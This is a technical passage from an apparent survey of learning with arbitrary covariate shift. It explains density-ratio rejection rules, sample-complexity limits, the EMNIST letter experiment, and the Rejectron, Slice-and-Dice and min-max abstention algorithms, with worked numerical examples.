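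A rejection rule needs less accurate estimates than these tests require. An average log ratio of 40 corresponds to ratios of around 10^17, and the rule only has to establish that they exceed 10. The density chasm is therefore a smaller problem for rejection than for weighting. Rejection is difficult for inputs with ratios near the threshold k, and a test of the average log ratio provides little evidence about them.

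Some estimation failures can be detected without knowing the true ratio. *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) recommends plotting the estimated log ratios of both samples. If they are very positive for one sample and very negative for the other, the distributions probably have little overlap, and the exact values are unreliable.

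### How sure one can be of an estimated ratio

It is easy to calculate a confidence bound on the ratio for a group of inputs fixed in advance. If none of 1,000 training inputs falls in group E, then P(E) is below 0.003 with 95% confidence. If Q(E) is 0.10, the ratio Q(E)/P(E) is then at least 33, which justifies rejecting E at k = 10. We cannot calculate such a bound for a single photograph that has never occurred before.

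*Two-sample comparison through additive tree models for density ratios* (2025) fits a statistical model that gives an interval for the log ratio at each input. In some 20-dimensional tests, these intervals contained the true value less often than they should have, but they rarely placed the ratio on the wrong side of 1. Such intervals could support a threshold of k = 1, which depends only on which side of 1 the ratio is on, but a threshold of k = 10 also depends on the ratio's size.

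Particle physicists also need error bars on learned ratios. *Frequentist Uncertainties on Neural Density Ratios with wifi Ensembles* (2025) derives them for ensembles of neural networks from the standard large-sample theory of likelihood. When the ratio is smooth enough relative to the dimension, Holzmann and Meister obtain a normal approximation, which is the usual basis for confidence intervals. Both results depend on conditions that the operator has to accept without proof.

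Without such conditions, intervals can be too wide to be useful. *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* (2026) proves this for the average log ratio between two densities, taken over inputs from a third distribution. The result holds even if both densities are known exactly and only the third distribution has to be sampled.

1. Mix a small share α of the first density into the third distribution, or mix in the same share of the second density instead.
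2. A sample of N inputs contains nothing from the added part with probability (1 − α)^N, and then it looks the same in both cases.
3. The two mixtures have different average log ratios. The gap is α times the sum of the two Kullback–Leibler divergences between the densities, one in each direction.
4. An interval that is valid for every distribution must usually contain both averages, so it must usually be at least as wide as the gap.

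With 1,000 samples, a 95% interval and α = 0.001, the paper's bound implies that the interval is at least as wide as the gap in at least 73% of samples. If the two densities are normal distributions over 10,000 pixels whose means differ by one standard deviation in every pixel, the two divergences add up to 10,000 and the gap is 10, which is a factor of about 22,000 in the ratio itself. The gap is this large because a few unseen inputs could have a huge log ratio. Those few inputs cannot change the share of inputs that a rule rejects by nearly as much, so that share is much easier to measure.

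Bordino and Berrett (2025), in *Density Ratio Permutation Tests*, note that most existing work gives guarantees for estimating the ratio but offers little statistical inference about it. They propose a test of whether a given ratio is correct as a whole. The test pools the two samples and repeatedly reshuffles which inputs count as test inputs, favoring arrangements that put high-ratio inputs in the test sample. If the proposed ratio is correct, the real dataset should look like one of the reshuffled ones. The test is valid for any sample size if the ratio was fixed beforehand. If the ratio was estimated from part of the same data, false alarms become more frequent, by an amount that depends on the estimation error. A ratio that passes may still be wrong where data are sparse.

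### The limit set by repeated inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues show that no method can learn the density ratio in general. If there are |X| possible inputs, far fewer than √|X| samples are not enough to tell whether P and Q are equal or have no inputs in common.

In the first of two possible situations, P and Q are both uniform over all of X. In the second, X is split at random into two equal halves, and P is uniform over one half and Q over the other. An input that appears in both samples rules out the second situation, while repeats within a sample are twice as probable in the second situation as in the first. If no input appears twice, the samples are two random collections of different inputs in either situation, so the data contain no evidence about which situation is real.

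The number of samples needed for a repeat follows from the birthday problem. Among 23 people, there is about an even chance that two share a birthday, even though there are 365 days, because 23 people form 253 pairs. The number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size, so repeats among |X| possible inputs become likely at around √|X| samples. With a million possible inputs and 100 samples from each distribution, the chance of any repeat is only about 2% in either situation. With 1,000 samples from each, about one input on average will appear in both samples if the distributions are equal.

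Images are far beyond this range. A black-and-white image of 8 by 8 pixels has 2^64 possible values, the square root of which is 2^32, or about 4.3 billion. For 28 by 28 pixels, the usual size in research on handwritten characters, the square root is 2^392, or about 10^118. Even this many samples would only be enough to tell whether the two distributions overlap, and estimating the ratio at every image would take more.

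If P and Q are equal, every ratio is 1 and the rule should accept everything. If they have no common inputs, every test input has an infinite ratio and the rule should reject them all. A procedure that cannot distinguish these cases rejects the same share ρ of new inputs in both. Its training rejection rate is then about ρ when P and Q are equal, and it answers a share 1 − ρ of the test inputs without relevant training data when they have no common inputs.

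A random split of all images is artificial. Real distributions have regularities, and the smoothness that Holzmann and Meister assume would exclude such a split. The result means that every successful estimate from samples depends on a stated or unstated assumption of this kind.

### What a limited distinguisher still provides

A distinguisher can find only those differences between P and Q that some function in its class expresses, so the choice of class is an assumption about how P and Q differ. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this with half-spaces, which divide the inputs with a single straight boundary. Half-spaces cannot detect a dense cluster of test inputs in the middle of the training data, because no straight boundary separates the cluster from its surroundings.

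Suppose P is uniform between 0 and 1, and Q draws 70% of its inputs from P and the other 30% uniformly from an interval of width 0.01 around the middle. The density ratio in that interval is 30.7. If a distinguisher can only split the line at one point, the highest ratio it can get is about 1.3, from a side with 65% of the test inputs and 51% of the training inputs. With k = 10, it would accept the whole cluster, which a distinguisher that can pick out an interval would find.

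An estimated rule weakens the error guarantee when it accepts inputs whose true ratio is above k. Accepted inputs with a true ratio of at most k contribute at most ke to the test error, by the earlier proof. The other accepted inputs contribute at most their total probability under Q. So if the rule fails to reject a high-ratio cluster containing 30% of the test inputs, the limit on the test error rises from ke to ke + 0.30.

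Held-out data are enough to estimate both rejection rates, even if the distinguisher is poor and the estimated ratio is wrong, and regardless of how many possible inputs there are. The training rejection rate is estimated by the fraction of training inputs the rule rejects, counting only inputs that were not used to build it. If the rule rejects 10 out of 1,000 such inputs, the rate is about 1%, with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points.

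The operator can also choose the threshold to reject training inputs at a desired rate. Hu and Lei (2020), in *A Distribution-Free Test of Covariate Shift Using Conformal Prediction*, use the fact that the rank of a new input's score among held-out scores is uniformly distributed if all the inputs come from the same distribution. With 999 held-out training inputs, a rule that rejects any input scoring above the tenth-highest of them therefore rejects a fresh training input with probability 1%, on average over held-out samples. This holds for any score. Calibration doesn't matter because the operator doesn't convert scores into ratios, but the k in the error guarantee is then unknown.

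A bad distinguisher causes missed errors more than unnoticed false alarms. A score chosen at random would still meet the 1% limit on training rejections, but it would reject only about 1% of test inputs, whatever was wrong with them.

### The letter-recognition experiment

In 2020, Goldwasser and colleagues tested a thresholded distinguisher on EMNIST, a public collection of handwritten characters. They used eight lower-case letters (a, d, e, h, l, n, r and t), each with more than 10,000 images. They set aside 3,000 images of each letter and kept 7,000, so the sample from P had 56,000 images.

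The experiment used two test sets of 48,000 images each. Half of each set consisted of the held-out lower-case images. In the "natural" test set, the other half showed upper-case versions of the same eight letters, and the correct answer for an A was the same as for an a. In the "adversarial" test set, the other half came from an attacker who took one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 near-copies of it. Each copy differed from the original in a single pixel, by at most 4 steps on a scale of 256, a change too small to see.

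The classifier was either a random forest, with an error rate of 3.6% on fresh lower-case letters, or a small neural network, with an error rate of 1.3%. A separate distinguisher learned to tell the training images from the test images. This procedure is a single round of URejectron, the unsupervised algorithm in the same paper. On both test sets, some cut-offs on the distinguisher's score gave both a low training rejection rate and a low error rate among accepted test images. The system rejected mostly upper-case letters or near-copies.

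For comparison, they trained SelectiveNet, a 2019 neural network by Geifman and El-Yaniv that learns to classify and reject together, without using test inputs. They set its target acceptance rate to 70%.

| Images | SelectiveNet's rejection rate | SelectiveNet's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-case letters (P) | 21.08% | 0.02% |
| Natural test set | 45.89% | 0.81% |
| Adversarial test set | 24.04% | 76.78% |

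SelectiveNet did very well on the upper-case letters, which look unusual individually. But it accepted most of the near-copies, because it judges each input separately and so cannot detect repetition.

The 76.78% error rate does not quite fit the description of the adversarial test set. Error rates in this experiment are calculated among accepted images, and SelectiveNet accepted 75.96% of the test images. Near-copies make up half of the test set, so they can be at most 66% of the accepted images. The remaining errors would have to come from ordinary lower-case letters, which SelectiveNet almost always classified correctly. Perhaps the error rate covers a different mixture of images. The comparison would have the same result if the error rate were 50% or 60%.

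Goldwasser and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, and both shifts in it are easy to detect. An ordinary lower-case letter has a density ratio of about 0.5, because such letters make up half of the test set. Near-copies of one image make up a sixteenth of the test set, so even if ten of the 56,000 training images closely resembled that image, the ratio would be 350. An estimate wrong by a factor of ten would still lead to the right decision. A distinguisher could also succeed on the near-copies by memorising eight images. The results therefore support the claim that test inputs can together reveal massive repetition that is invisible in any single input. They are not evidence that a distinguisher can separate a ratio of 2 from a ratio of 12, or find an attacker who sends one input in a thousand.

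Later work has used estimated ratios on harder problems, though mostly not to decide which inputs to answer. *E-valuator* (2025) comes close to a rejection rule. It monitors AI agents by estimating a density ratio from a verifier's scores for an agent's steps, and it raises an alarm when the ratio crosses a threshold set on held-out runs. With simple logistic regression and a few hundred calibration examples, it controlled the false-alarm rate and detected more than the alternatives did. However, its distinguisher takes short sequences of scores as input, which are far simpler than images.

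*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) estimated ratios for weighted conformal prediction on ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs, and iWildCam, a set of wildlife camera pictures. It used a neural network with ten intermediate steps between P and Q. Learning the ratio directly from the inputs was difficult in every experiment, but worked better when the network received only the vector of scores that the prediction model assigned to the possible labels.

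That shortcut suits conformal prediction, which uses only the scores, but it can make a rejection rule accept inputs it should reject, because all inputs with the same scores get the same ratio. Suppose the classifier in the five-group example gives groups A and E the same scores. Together they make up 0.40 of the test distribution and 0.60 of the training distribution, so both get a ratio of 0.67, and the rule accepts all of group E.

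## Rejecting where classifiers disagree

Every estimate of the density ratio from samples depends on an assumption about how P and Q differ. Goldwasser and colleagues instead assume that the true labeling function f belongs to a known class C of limited VC dimension. The training data then often determine an input's label, regardless of its density ratio. The learner needs to reject only where functions in C that fit the training data assign different labels, and only if many test inputs lie there.

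### What a PQ learner must achieve

A PQ learner receives n inputs from P, labelled by some f in C, and n unlabelled inputs from Q. It returns a classifier h and an accepted set S. The goal is

training rejection rate + test error ≤ ε,

and the learner must reach it with probability at least 1 − δ for every f in C and every pair of distributions P and Q. A class is PQ learnable if one algorithm does this for all positive ε and δ, in polynomial time and with a number of examples that is polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ. The definition places no limit on the density ratio.

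The sum uses the training rejection rate because no useful limit on the test rejection rate can hold for every Q. The two earlier bounds on the test rejection rate hold for any accepted set, so they apply to a PQ learner even if it never computes a ratio. One bound is the training rejection rate plus the total variation distance. The other is a number t times the training rejection rate, plus the probability under Q of inputs with a ratio above t. So if the training rejection rate is exactly zero, the learner answers every test input outside the blind spots.

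A PQ learner can also handle several test distributions at once. Goldwasser and colleagues mix P with the test distributions Q₁ to Q_j in equal parts and run the learner on the mixture with a target of ε/(j + 1). The training rejection rate, the error on P and the errors on all j test distributions then add up to at most ε.

### Rejectron

Their main algorithm, Rejectron, starts by running an ERM on the labelled training data to get h. At first it accepts everything. It then repeats the following steps:

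1. Give each function c in C a score. The score is the share of test inputs that the system still accepts and on which c disagrees with h, minus Λ times the share of training inputs on which c disagrees with h.
2. Find the function with the highest score.
3. If that score is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, reject every input on which this function disagrees with h, and go back to step 1.

The default weight is Λ = n + 1. A single disagreement on the training data then lowers the score by (n + 1)/n, while all the test inputs together can raise it by at most 1. Every function Rejectron uses to reject inputs therefore agrees with h on the whole training set.

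Step 2 looks difficult because C may contain infinitely many functions, but an ERM can do it if the learner flips some labels:

1. Label each training input with h(x), and include Λ copies of it.
2. Label each accepted test input with the opposite of h(x), and include it once.
3. Run the ERM on this artificial dataset.

A function c makes Λ mistakes for each training input on which it disagrees with h, and one mistake for each accepted test input on which it agrees with h. Its total number of mistakes is the number of accepted test inputs minus n times its score. The number of accepted test inputs does not depend on c, so the function with the fewest mistakes has the highest score.

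### Intervals on a line

Let C be the functions that label everything inside some interval positive and everything outside it negative, including the function that labels everything negative. Suppose the training inputs are at 10, 20, ..., 90, all labelled negative. The ERM returns the function that is negative everywhere. The true interval could still lie in any gap between neighbouring training inputs, or beyond either end.

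Now 100 test inputs arrive. Forty of them are between 30 and 40, fifteen are between 70 and 80, and the other gaps have at most six each. To build the artificial dataset, the learner labels the training inputs negative and repeats each one 101 times, then adds the test inputs with positive labels. An interval that covers the forty test inputs between 30 and 40 makes 60 mistakes. Extending it to 80 would capture more test inputs but add at least 404 mistakes, because it would then contain the training inputs at 40, 50, 60 and 70.

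With ε = 0.1, Rejectron rejects the forty test inputs in the first round and the fifteen in the second. In the third round the best score is 0.06, so it stops and labels everything else negative. In the worst case the true interval covers one of the remaining gaps, and the system gets six of the 100 test inputs wrong.

Two gaps may be a large part of P when there are only nine training inputs, but with 1,000 training inputs from a continuous P, an average gap has a probability of about 0.001. Rejectron can reject at most nine gaps, since each has to contain more than 10% of the test inputs. The nine widest gaps have a total probability of only about 0.05 on average. The widest has a probability of about 0.0075, so a rejected gap usually has a density ratio above 13, although Rejectron never calculates this ratio.

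The result is quite different if some training inputs are positive. Suppose the inputs at 40, 50 and 60 are positive, those at 10, 20, 80 and 90 are negative, and the ERM returns the interval from 40 to 60 as h. Every interval that fits these labels contains 40 to 60 and stays between 20 and 80, so it can disagree with h only between 20 and 40 and between 60 and 80. If more than a fraction ε of the test inputs fall in these two regions, Rejectron rejects all of those inputs in one round and makes no errors on the rest.

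The hard rule would reject a dense cluster of test inputs at 45 because its ratio would be very high. Rejectron accepts the cluster because every function that fits the training data labels it positive. This is safe if the true function is an interval, but otherwise the cluster could be an attacker's repeated error, which Rejectron would miss.

In the five-group example, h errs on about 7% of test inputs, so Rejectron with ε = 0.05 must reject something before it stops. Group E has no training examples, and if C contains a function that disagrees with h only there, that function scores 0.10. The outcome for group D depends on C. The ten or so training examples from D may not rule out a function that disagrees with h on half of the group, which is 6% of the test inputs, and Rejectron would then reject that half. If they rule out disagreement on all but the 14% of D that h gets wrong, Rejectron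 can accept the whole group despite its ratio of 12.

### Why few errors and few false alarms remain

The argument for the test error is short because the true function is one of the candidates.

1. The ERM's function h fits all the training labels, so f and h agree on the whole training set.
2. The score of f is therefore the share of test inputs that the system accepts and h gets wrong.
3. When Rejectron stops, no function has a score above ε. The error on the test sample is therefore at most ε.

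This conclusion is certain for any test sample, even one that an attacker chose. It is probabilistic only for fresh inputs from Q, where the proof's error bound doubles from ε to 2ε.

The argument for the training rejection rate uses the number of rounds.

1. Each round rejects more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.
2. The rejected region depends on h and on one further function per round. A class of VC dimension d can label 2n inputs in at most (2n)^d ways, so the number of possible rejected regions, as far as these inputs can distinguish them, is at most about (2n)^(d/ε).
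3. Rejectron rejects no training input. A fixed region with probability ξ under P contains none of n training inputs with probability at most e^(−ξn).
4. For it to be unlikely that any of the possible regions is both large and empty, ξ has to be about d ln(2n)/(εn). The training rejection rate is therefore at most of this order.

Up to logarithmic factors, the test error is of order ε and the training rejection rate is of order d/(nε). Their product is d/n, which is also the usual size of e, the classifier's error rate under P. The hard rule has the same tradeoff, since the product of its bounds on these two rates, ke and 1/k, is e. Choosing ε in Rejectron is therefore similar to choosing k.

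### URejectron

URejectron chooses the accepted set without labels, by comparing pairs of functions in C rather than comparing candidates with h. It looks for two functions that agree on the training inputs but disagree on more than a share ε of the accepted test inputs, rejects the inputs on which they disagree, and repeats. Because h and f are both in C and agree on the training inputs, the error on the test sample is again at most ε when the algorithm stops, whichever function in C is the true f.

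The same accepted set works for any classifier in C that fits the training labels, but the optimisation problem is harder. The ERM has to search over all functions of the form "c and c′ disagree on x", with training inputs labelled 0 and test inputs labelled 1. Goldwasser and colleagues also point out that URejectron suits problems with more than two labels. Their letter-recognition experiment used a simplified version with a single round.

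URejectron also rejects some inputs unnecessarily. In the interval example with positive training inputs at 40 and 50, it would reject a cluster of test inputs at 45, because one interval could cover the cluster and another could leave it out without either containing a training input. Rejectron would accept the cluster because it uses the labels at 40 and 50.

Two classifiers can disagree on a cluster of test inputs that a single classifier cannot separate from the training data. For example, two half-spaces with slightly different boundaries disagree on a thin wedge, which no single half-space could isolate. If the wedge contains many test inputs and no training inputs, both algorithms can reject it.

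### What the theorem promises in numbers

For Rejectron, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the test error is at most 2ε* and the training rejection rate is at most ε*, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

With d = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the first term is 0.281 and the second is 0.005, so ε* is about 0.29. The theorem then bounds the test error by 57% and the training rejection rate by 29%. With two labels, coin flips would have a test error of 50% without rejecting anything. With a million examples the bounds fall to 6.8% and 3.4%, and bounding the test error by 1% requires about 60 million examples.

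Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a guarantee against what they call a white-box adversary, who knows f, h and the algorithm. After the learner has chosen h, someone draws a true test set from P, and the adversary replaces any number of its inputs. Rejectron sees only the altered set. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error on the altered set and its rejection rate on the true set are both at most √(2d log₂(2n)/n) + log₂(1/δ)/n, whatever the adversary does. For the same d, n and δ, this bound is 0.17, so the inputs that the adversary left unchanged but Rejectron rejects make up at most 17% of the whole set.

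These guarantees are weak partly because the proofs have to cover every class of a given VC dimension and every P and Q. In practice, the training rejection rate may be far below its bound. The bound on the test error holds only if f belongs to C.

### Why the square root remains

An ordinary learner tested on P has an error of about d/n, while the sum in PQ learning is of order √(d/n). An earlier section showed with small numbers that this larger rate can be unavoidable, and the general proof uses the same construction.

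Let C be the functions that label exactly d whole numbers positive. P is uniform over the numbers from 1 to 8n, and Q is uniform over the first N of them, where N = √(8dn). The d positive numbers are a random selection from the first N. Every number that can occur at test time has the same density ratio, 8n/N = √(8n/d).

1. A given number appears among the n training inputs with probability at most n/(8n) = 1/8. On average, the learner therefore sees at most an eighth of the first N numbers and an eighth of the positive ones.
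2. These two fractions add up to at most 1/4 on average. By Markov's inequality, their sum is at most 1/2 with probability at least one half. In that case at least half of the N numbers and half of the positive ones are unseen.
3. The unseen numbers look alike to the learner, so it loses nothing by treating them all in the same way. If it rejects them, the training rejection rate is at least (N/2)/(8n) = √(d/(32n)).
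4. If it labels them all negative, the test error is at least (d/2)/N, which is also √(d/(32n)). Labelling them all positive is worse, provided n is at least 2d.
5. The expected sum of training rejection rate and test error is therefore at least ½√(d/(32n)).

Step 5 averages over the possible choices of f, so for every learner, at least one f gives a sum this large. More unlabelled test inputs would not help, since the argument holds even if the learner knows Q.

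For d = 10 and n = 10,000, the lower bound is 0.0028, while the limits from the theorem add up to 0.86. The two have the same form apart from a logarithm, but their constants are so different that neither usefully predicts how well Rejectron will do on a particular problem.

The hard rule's bound of 2√e also has this form when e is near d/n. Its best threshold is then near √(n/d), and every contested number in the construction has a ratio about 2.8 times that. Learning from samples therefore costs no more than a constant and a logarithm compared with knowing P and Q exactly, if one judges both by their worst case. (The rate can be faster when the loss charges for rejected test inputs instead, as the next section explains.)

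There also have to be many unlabelled test inputs. For the version with an adversary, Goldwasser and colleagues prove a lower bound of order √(d/min(m, n)), where m is the number of test inputs. So in the worst case, a million labelled examples are of little use if there are only a hundred test inputs.

### Noisy labels

So far we have assumed that some function in C fits every label exactly. Suppose instead that the best function in C is wrong on at most a fraction η of the labelled examples, both in training and at test time. In ordinary learning, enough data would bring the error close to η, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that no PQ learner can guarantee a sum below √(η/8), however many examples it has.

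In an example with η = 0.02, there are eleven inputs, and C contains the functions that label exactly one input positive. P gives probability 0.01 to each of the first ten inputs and 0.90 to the last, and every training label is negative. Q is uniform over the first ten, and at test time one of them, chosen at random, is positive. The function that labels only this input positive is never wrong at test time and is wrong on 1% of the training data.

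The training data contain no evidence about which of the ten inputs is positive. Rejecting all ten gives a training rejection rate of 0.10, and labelling them all negative gives a test error of 0.10. Because all ten have a density ratio of 10, a mistake rate of 1% in training becomes a loss of 10%.

Rejectron also needs a smaller Λ here, because with Λ = n + 1, one wrong training label can rule out the best function in C. Goldwasser and colleagues lower Λ to about 1/√(8η), which is 2.5 for η = 0.02. A function that disagrees with h on some training inputs can then still have a positive score, as long as the share of test inputs on which they disagree is more than Λ times the share of training inputs on which they do.

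Λ works much like the threshold k, except that Rejectron compares shares of whole regions instead of ratios at single inputs, and considers only regions where some function in C disagrees with h. Adding up the rejections over all rounds shows that Rejectron rejects at most 1/Λ of the training sample, just as the hard rule rejects at most 1/k of P.

With unlimited data, the resulting guarantee bounds the test error by 2√(2η) + 2η and the training rejection rate by 4√(2η). For η = 0.02, these bounds are 0.44 and 0.80. The guarantee has the right dependence on η but is close to useless at a noise level of 2%.

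Random label errors are less harmful than systematic ones. Under Massart noise, each input's training label is wrong with some probability below one half, so the correct label can be recovered from repeated examples. The learner can train a classifier on a separate set of noisy examples, use it to relabel the n training inputs, and run Rejectron as if there had been no noise. This remedy fails in the construction above because the crucial training label is wrong every time. Where it does work, the separate set needs on the order of dn²/δ² examples or more, which is 400 billion before constants for d = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05.

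### Slice-and-Dice

Rejectron needs few rounds, but each round calls an ERM on a dataset that may not be fit by any function in C. For many classes, finding the function with the fewest mistakes on such data is far harder than fitting data that some function in C fits perfectly. In *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, a different paper from the one with the soft rule, Kalai and Kanade (2021) ask how much of this difficulty is necessary.

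Kalai and Kanade show that PQ learning is as hard as reliable learning, up to polynomial factors. A positive reliable learner receives data with arbitrary label noise. Its false positive rate must be at most ε, and it may miss at most ε more of the positive examples than the best function in C that has no false positives. A negative reliable learner meets the same conditions with false positives and false negatives swapped, and reliable learning requires both. They note that standard software can approximate a positive reliable learner if negative examples are given a much higher weight.

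Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, first trains an ordinary classifier c on the labelled data and then slices the inputs into those that c labels negative and those that it labels positive. On the negative slice it works as follows:

1. Build a dataset that is half training examples with their true labels and half accepted test inputs, all labelled positive.
2. Run a positive reliable learner on it.
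3. If the learner's function labels less than ε/2 of the remaining test inputs positive, or if the remaining test inputs make up less than ε of Q, stop.
4. Otherwise, reject everything in the slice that the function labels positive, and repeat.

The true function f has no false positives on this dataset, because the training examples have f's labels and every test input is labeled positive. The reliable learner must therefore label almost as many test inputs positive as f does. Once it labels hardly any positive, f must also be negative on almost all the remaining test inputs, and c labels those inputs correctly as negative. Few training inputs are lost, since each round allows only a tiny false positive rate and there are at most (2/ε) ln(1/ε) rounds, or 46 for ε = 0.1. The positive slice works the same way with the labels reversed.

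A small example shows why the slicing is necessary. Let C contain the half-spaces in the plane whose boundary passes through the origin. The training inputs are two opposite points, u and −u, and a second opposite pair, v and −v, also occurs at test time. The labels of ±u do not determine those of ±v, so the system has to reject ±v and keep ±u. No line through the origin can separate the two pairs, because every such line has u and −u on different sides. After slicing, each slice contains one point from each pair, and a line through the origin can separate these two points.

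To prove the converse, Kalai and Kanade turn a PQ learner into a reliable learner. They use the negative examples of a noisy dataset as training data and the positive ones as unlabelled test inputs. The new classifier labels an input positive if the PQ learner rejects it or labels it positive. It has few false positives because the training inputs are all negative and the PQ learner rejects or misclassifies few of them.

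Two classes of functions on bit strings suggest how hard PQ learning is compared with other kinds of learning. A parity function is 1 if the number of ones in certain positions is odd, and 0 otherwise. If the training data give 110 the label 1 and 011 the label 0, then 101, their bitwise sum modulo 2, must have the label 1, but 001 could have either label. A PQ learner can therefore label every input that is a sum of training inputs and reject the rest. This is easy to compute, whereas learning parities from noisy labels is believed to be hard, and several cryptographic systems depend on that difficulty.

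In the parity example, the string 101 may have probability zero in training, and therefore an infinite density ratio, but the assumption about f still makes its label certain. A rule that uses only P and Q would have to reject it.

Conjunctions are functions that are positive when every bit in a certain set is 1. They are easy to learn in the ordinary way, but Kalai and Kanade show that a PQ learner for them could also be used to learn DNF formulas (conjunctions joined by "or"), a problem that has been open since 1984. PQ learning thus appears to be harder than ordinary learning and easier than learning with arbitrary noise.

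### Faster algorithms for well-behaved training inputs

The equivalence suggests that half-spaces are slow to learn in this setting, because the best reliable learners for them are believed to need time exponential in the square root of D, the number of input dimensions. Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, avoid this by requiring P to be a standard distribution, such as a Gaussian or the uniform distribution over bit strings, while Q can still be anything.

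The simplest case is a half-space whose boundary passes through the origin, with Gaussian training inputs and no label noise. With enough training data, the learner can estimate the boundary's direction almost exactly, and it needs no test inputs to do so or to set its rejection rule. It rejects an input if two half-spaces close to its estimate classify that input differently. Such inputs lie in a narrow region around the boundary that has little probability under the Gaussian, so the training rejection rate is small.

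If the boundary can be far from the origin, nearly all training inputs may have the same label. They then contain almost no information about the boundary's direction, and the test inputs might lie far out on the other side of it. Goel and colleagues handle this with a procedure that removes outliers from the test inputs:

1. Look for a polynomial p of low degree whose mean square over the accepted test inputs is much larger than under P.
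2. Find a cut-off for p(x)² such that the share of test inputs above it is at least 10/α times the share of training inputs above it, where α is a setting between 0 and 1.
3. Reject everything above the cut-off, and repeat until no such polynomial remains.

For example, let P be Gaussian with a variance of 1 in every direction, and suppose a quarter of the test inputs are 100 units from the origin in one particular direction. The coordinate in that direction has a mean square of 1 under P and about 2,500 among the test inputs. Rejecting inputs more than 5 units out in that direction removes all of these distant inputs and fewer than one in a million inputs drawn from P.

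Step 2 is also a density-ratio rule for regions, with a threshold of 10/α. When the procedure ends, the mean square of every low-degree polynomial over the accepted part of Q is at most 200/α times its mean square under P. This limits the error if f always lies between two polynomials that are close to each other under P. A polynomial fitted to the training labels is then also close to f on the accepted test inputs, with an error at most C/α times as large, where C is a constant. The hard rule's limit of ke has the same form.

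The next table gives the running times. D is the number of dimensions, and ε is the target for both the test error and the training rejection rate, apart from the unavoidable effect of noise.

| Class | Training inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Half-spaces, no label noise | Gaussian | D^O(log(1/ε)) |
| Half-spaces, noisy labels | Gaussian or uniform bits | D^Õ(1/ε⁴) |
| Intersections of ℓ half-spaces, noisy labels | Gaussian or uniform bits | D^Õ(ℓ⁶/ε⁴) |
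| Decision trees of size s, noisy labels | uniform bits | D^O(log(s/ε)) |

Goel and colleagues describe these as the first PQ algorithms for such classes whose running time is not exponential in a power of D. The algorithms are still far from practical use. For noisy half-spaces with ε = 0.1, the exponent of D is on the order of 1/ε⁴ = 10,000.

With noisy labels, the test error is at most a constant times λ/ρ, plus ε, where ρ is the permitted training rejection rate and λ is the smallest sum of training and test error that any function in the class achieves. If λ is known, choosing ρ = √λ makes the limits on test error and training rejection both of order √λ, which matches the lower bound for noisy labels.

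The word "tolerant" in the title refers mainly to a related model, testable learning with distribution shift, in which the learner either answers all test inputs or refuses the entire test set. Earlier algorithms compared the averages of low-degree polynomials in the two samples, and Goel and colleagues point out that a tiny shift could make these algorithms refuse a whole test set. Outlier removal can accept test sets at a total variation distance of order ε. In PQ learning, the same procedure keeps the training rejection rate below α times the total variation distance plus ε/2. For the five-group example, where the distance is 0.30, α = 0.1 gives a limit of 0.03 + ε/2.

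### Work from 2026

Recent papers continue to trade assumptions about P against running time. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) also fits a polynomial to the labelled training data, but it uses the resulting classifier to choose the accepted set, whereas the outlier removal of Goel and colleagues uses only the inputs. The newer method requires the gap between the polynomials above and below f to be small on average, while the older one requires the squared gap to be small on average. The newer condition is easier to meet, because a small mean square implies a small mean, but a small mean does not always imply a small mean square.

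*Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends selective prediction to imitation learning, in which a system learns to act from an expert's demonstrations, and allows the environment's dynamics to change arbitrarily. It concludes that any guarantee against arbitrary shift requires either structural assumptions or a system that sometimes declines to act.

*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) constructs a PQ learner region by region. The learner rejects some regions entirely and gives each of the others its own classifier or a constant label, with a total test error of at most 2ε. The paper also gives a PQ learner for half-spaces that works for any P, provided the learner can query the label of any point.

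With such queries, a learner can easily find the direction of a boundary through the origin. It draws points from a Gaussian, asks for their labels and averages the positive ones. The direction of this average is perpendicular to the boundary, and the resulting estimate correctly labels every input far enough from the boundary. An arbitrary P may have no inputs that far away, so the full algorithm trains several learners and accepts an input if at least one of them accepts it. An operator can use this method only if someone can label the artificial points, and a random image would usually look like noise.

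## Minimising worst-case cost without knowing the distributions

Rejectron limits test errors and training rejections separately. Kalai and Kanade's May 2021 paper, which also contains the soft rule, instead uses Chow's cost model, in which each rejected test input costs c and each error costs 1. Their algorithm, min-max abstention, never estimates a density ratio, but its average cost is nearly as low as the bound guaranteed for the soft rule with the best threshold for P and Q.

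The learner has n labelled training examples, n unlabelled test inputs and a classifier h fitted to the training data by empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The version space V is the set of all functions in the class C that fit every training label. If the labels contain no mistakes and the true function f belongs to C, both h and f are in V.

Kalai and Kanade warn that rejecting every test input on which functions in V disagree can mean rejecting everything, even when P and Q are equal. In the earlier interval example with nine training inputs, all negative, a short enough interval fits around any test input without touching a training input, so functions in V disagree on every test input. However, each interval in V fits inside a single gap between training inputs, so h cannot be wrong in all the gaps at once.

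Min-max abstention makes use of this. It gives each test input xᵢ a rejection probability aᵢ. If some function g in V were the true one, the cost would be

the average over the test inputs of c·aᵢ + (1 − aᵢ)·mᵢ,

where mᵢ is 1 if g and h disagree on xᵢ and 0 if they agree. The algorithm chooses the probabilities that minimise the largest such cost over all g in V.

In the interval example, 40 of the 100 test inputs lie in one gap, 15 in another and at most six in each of the rest. The classifier h labels everything negative, so it does worst when the true interval covers the gap with the most accepted inputs. The next table compares four choices at c = 0.2.

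| Choice | Expected rejections | Worst-case errors | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 40 | 0.400 |
| Reject every disputed input | 100 | 0 | 0.200 |
| Reject the two crowded gaps, like Rejectron | 55 | 6 | 0.170 |
| Min-max abstention | 43 | 6 | 0.146 |

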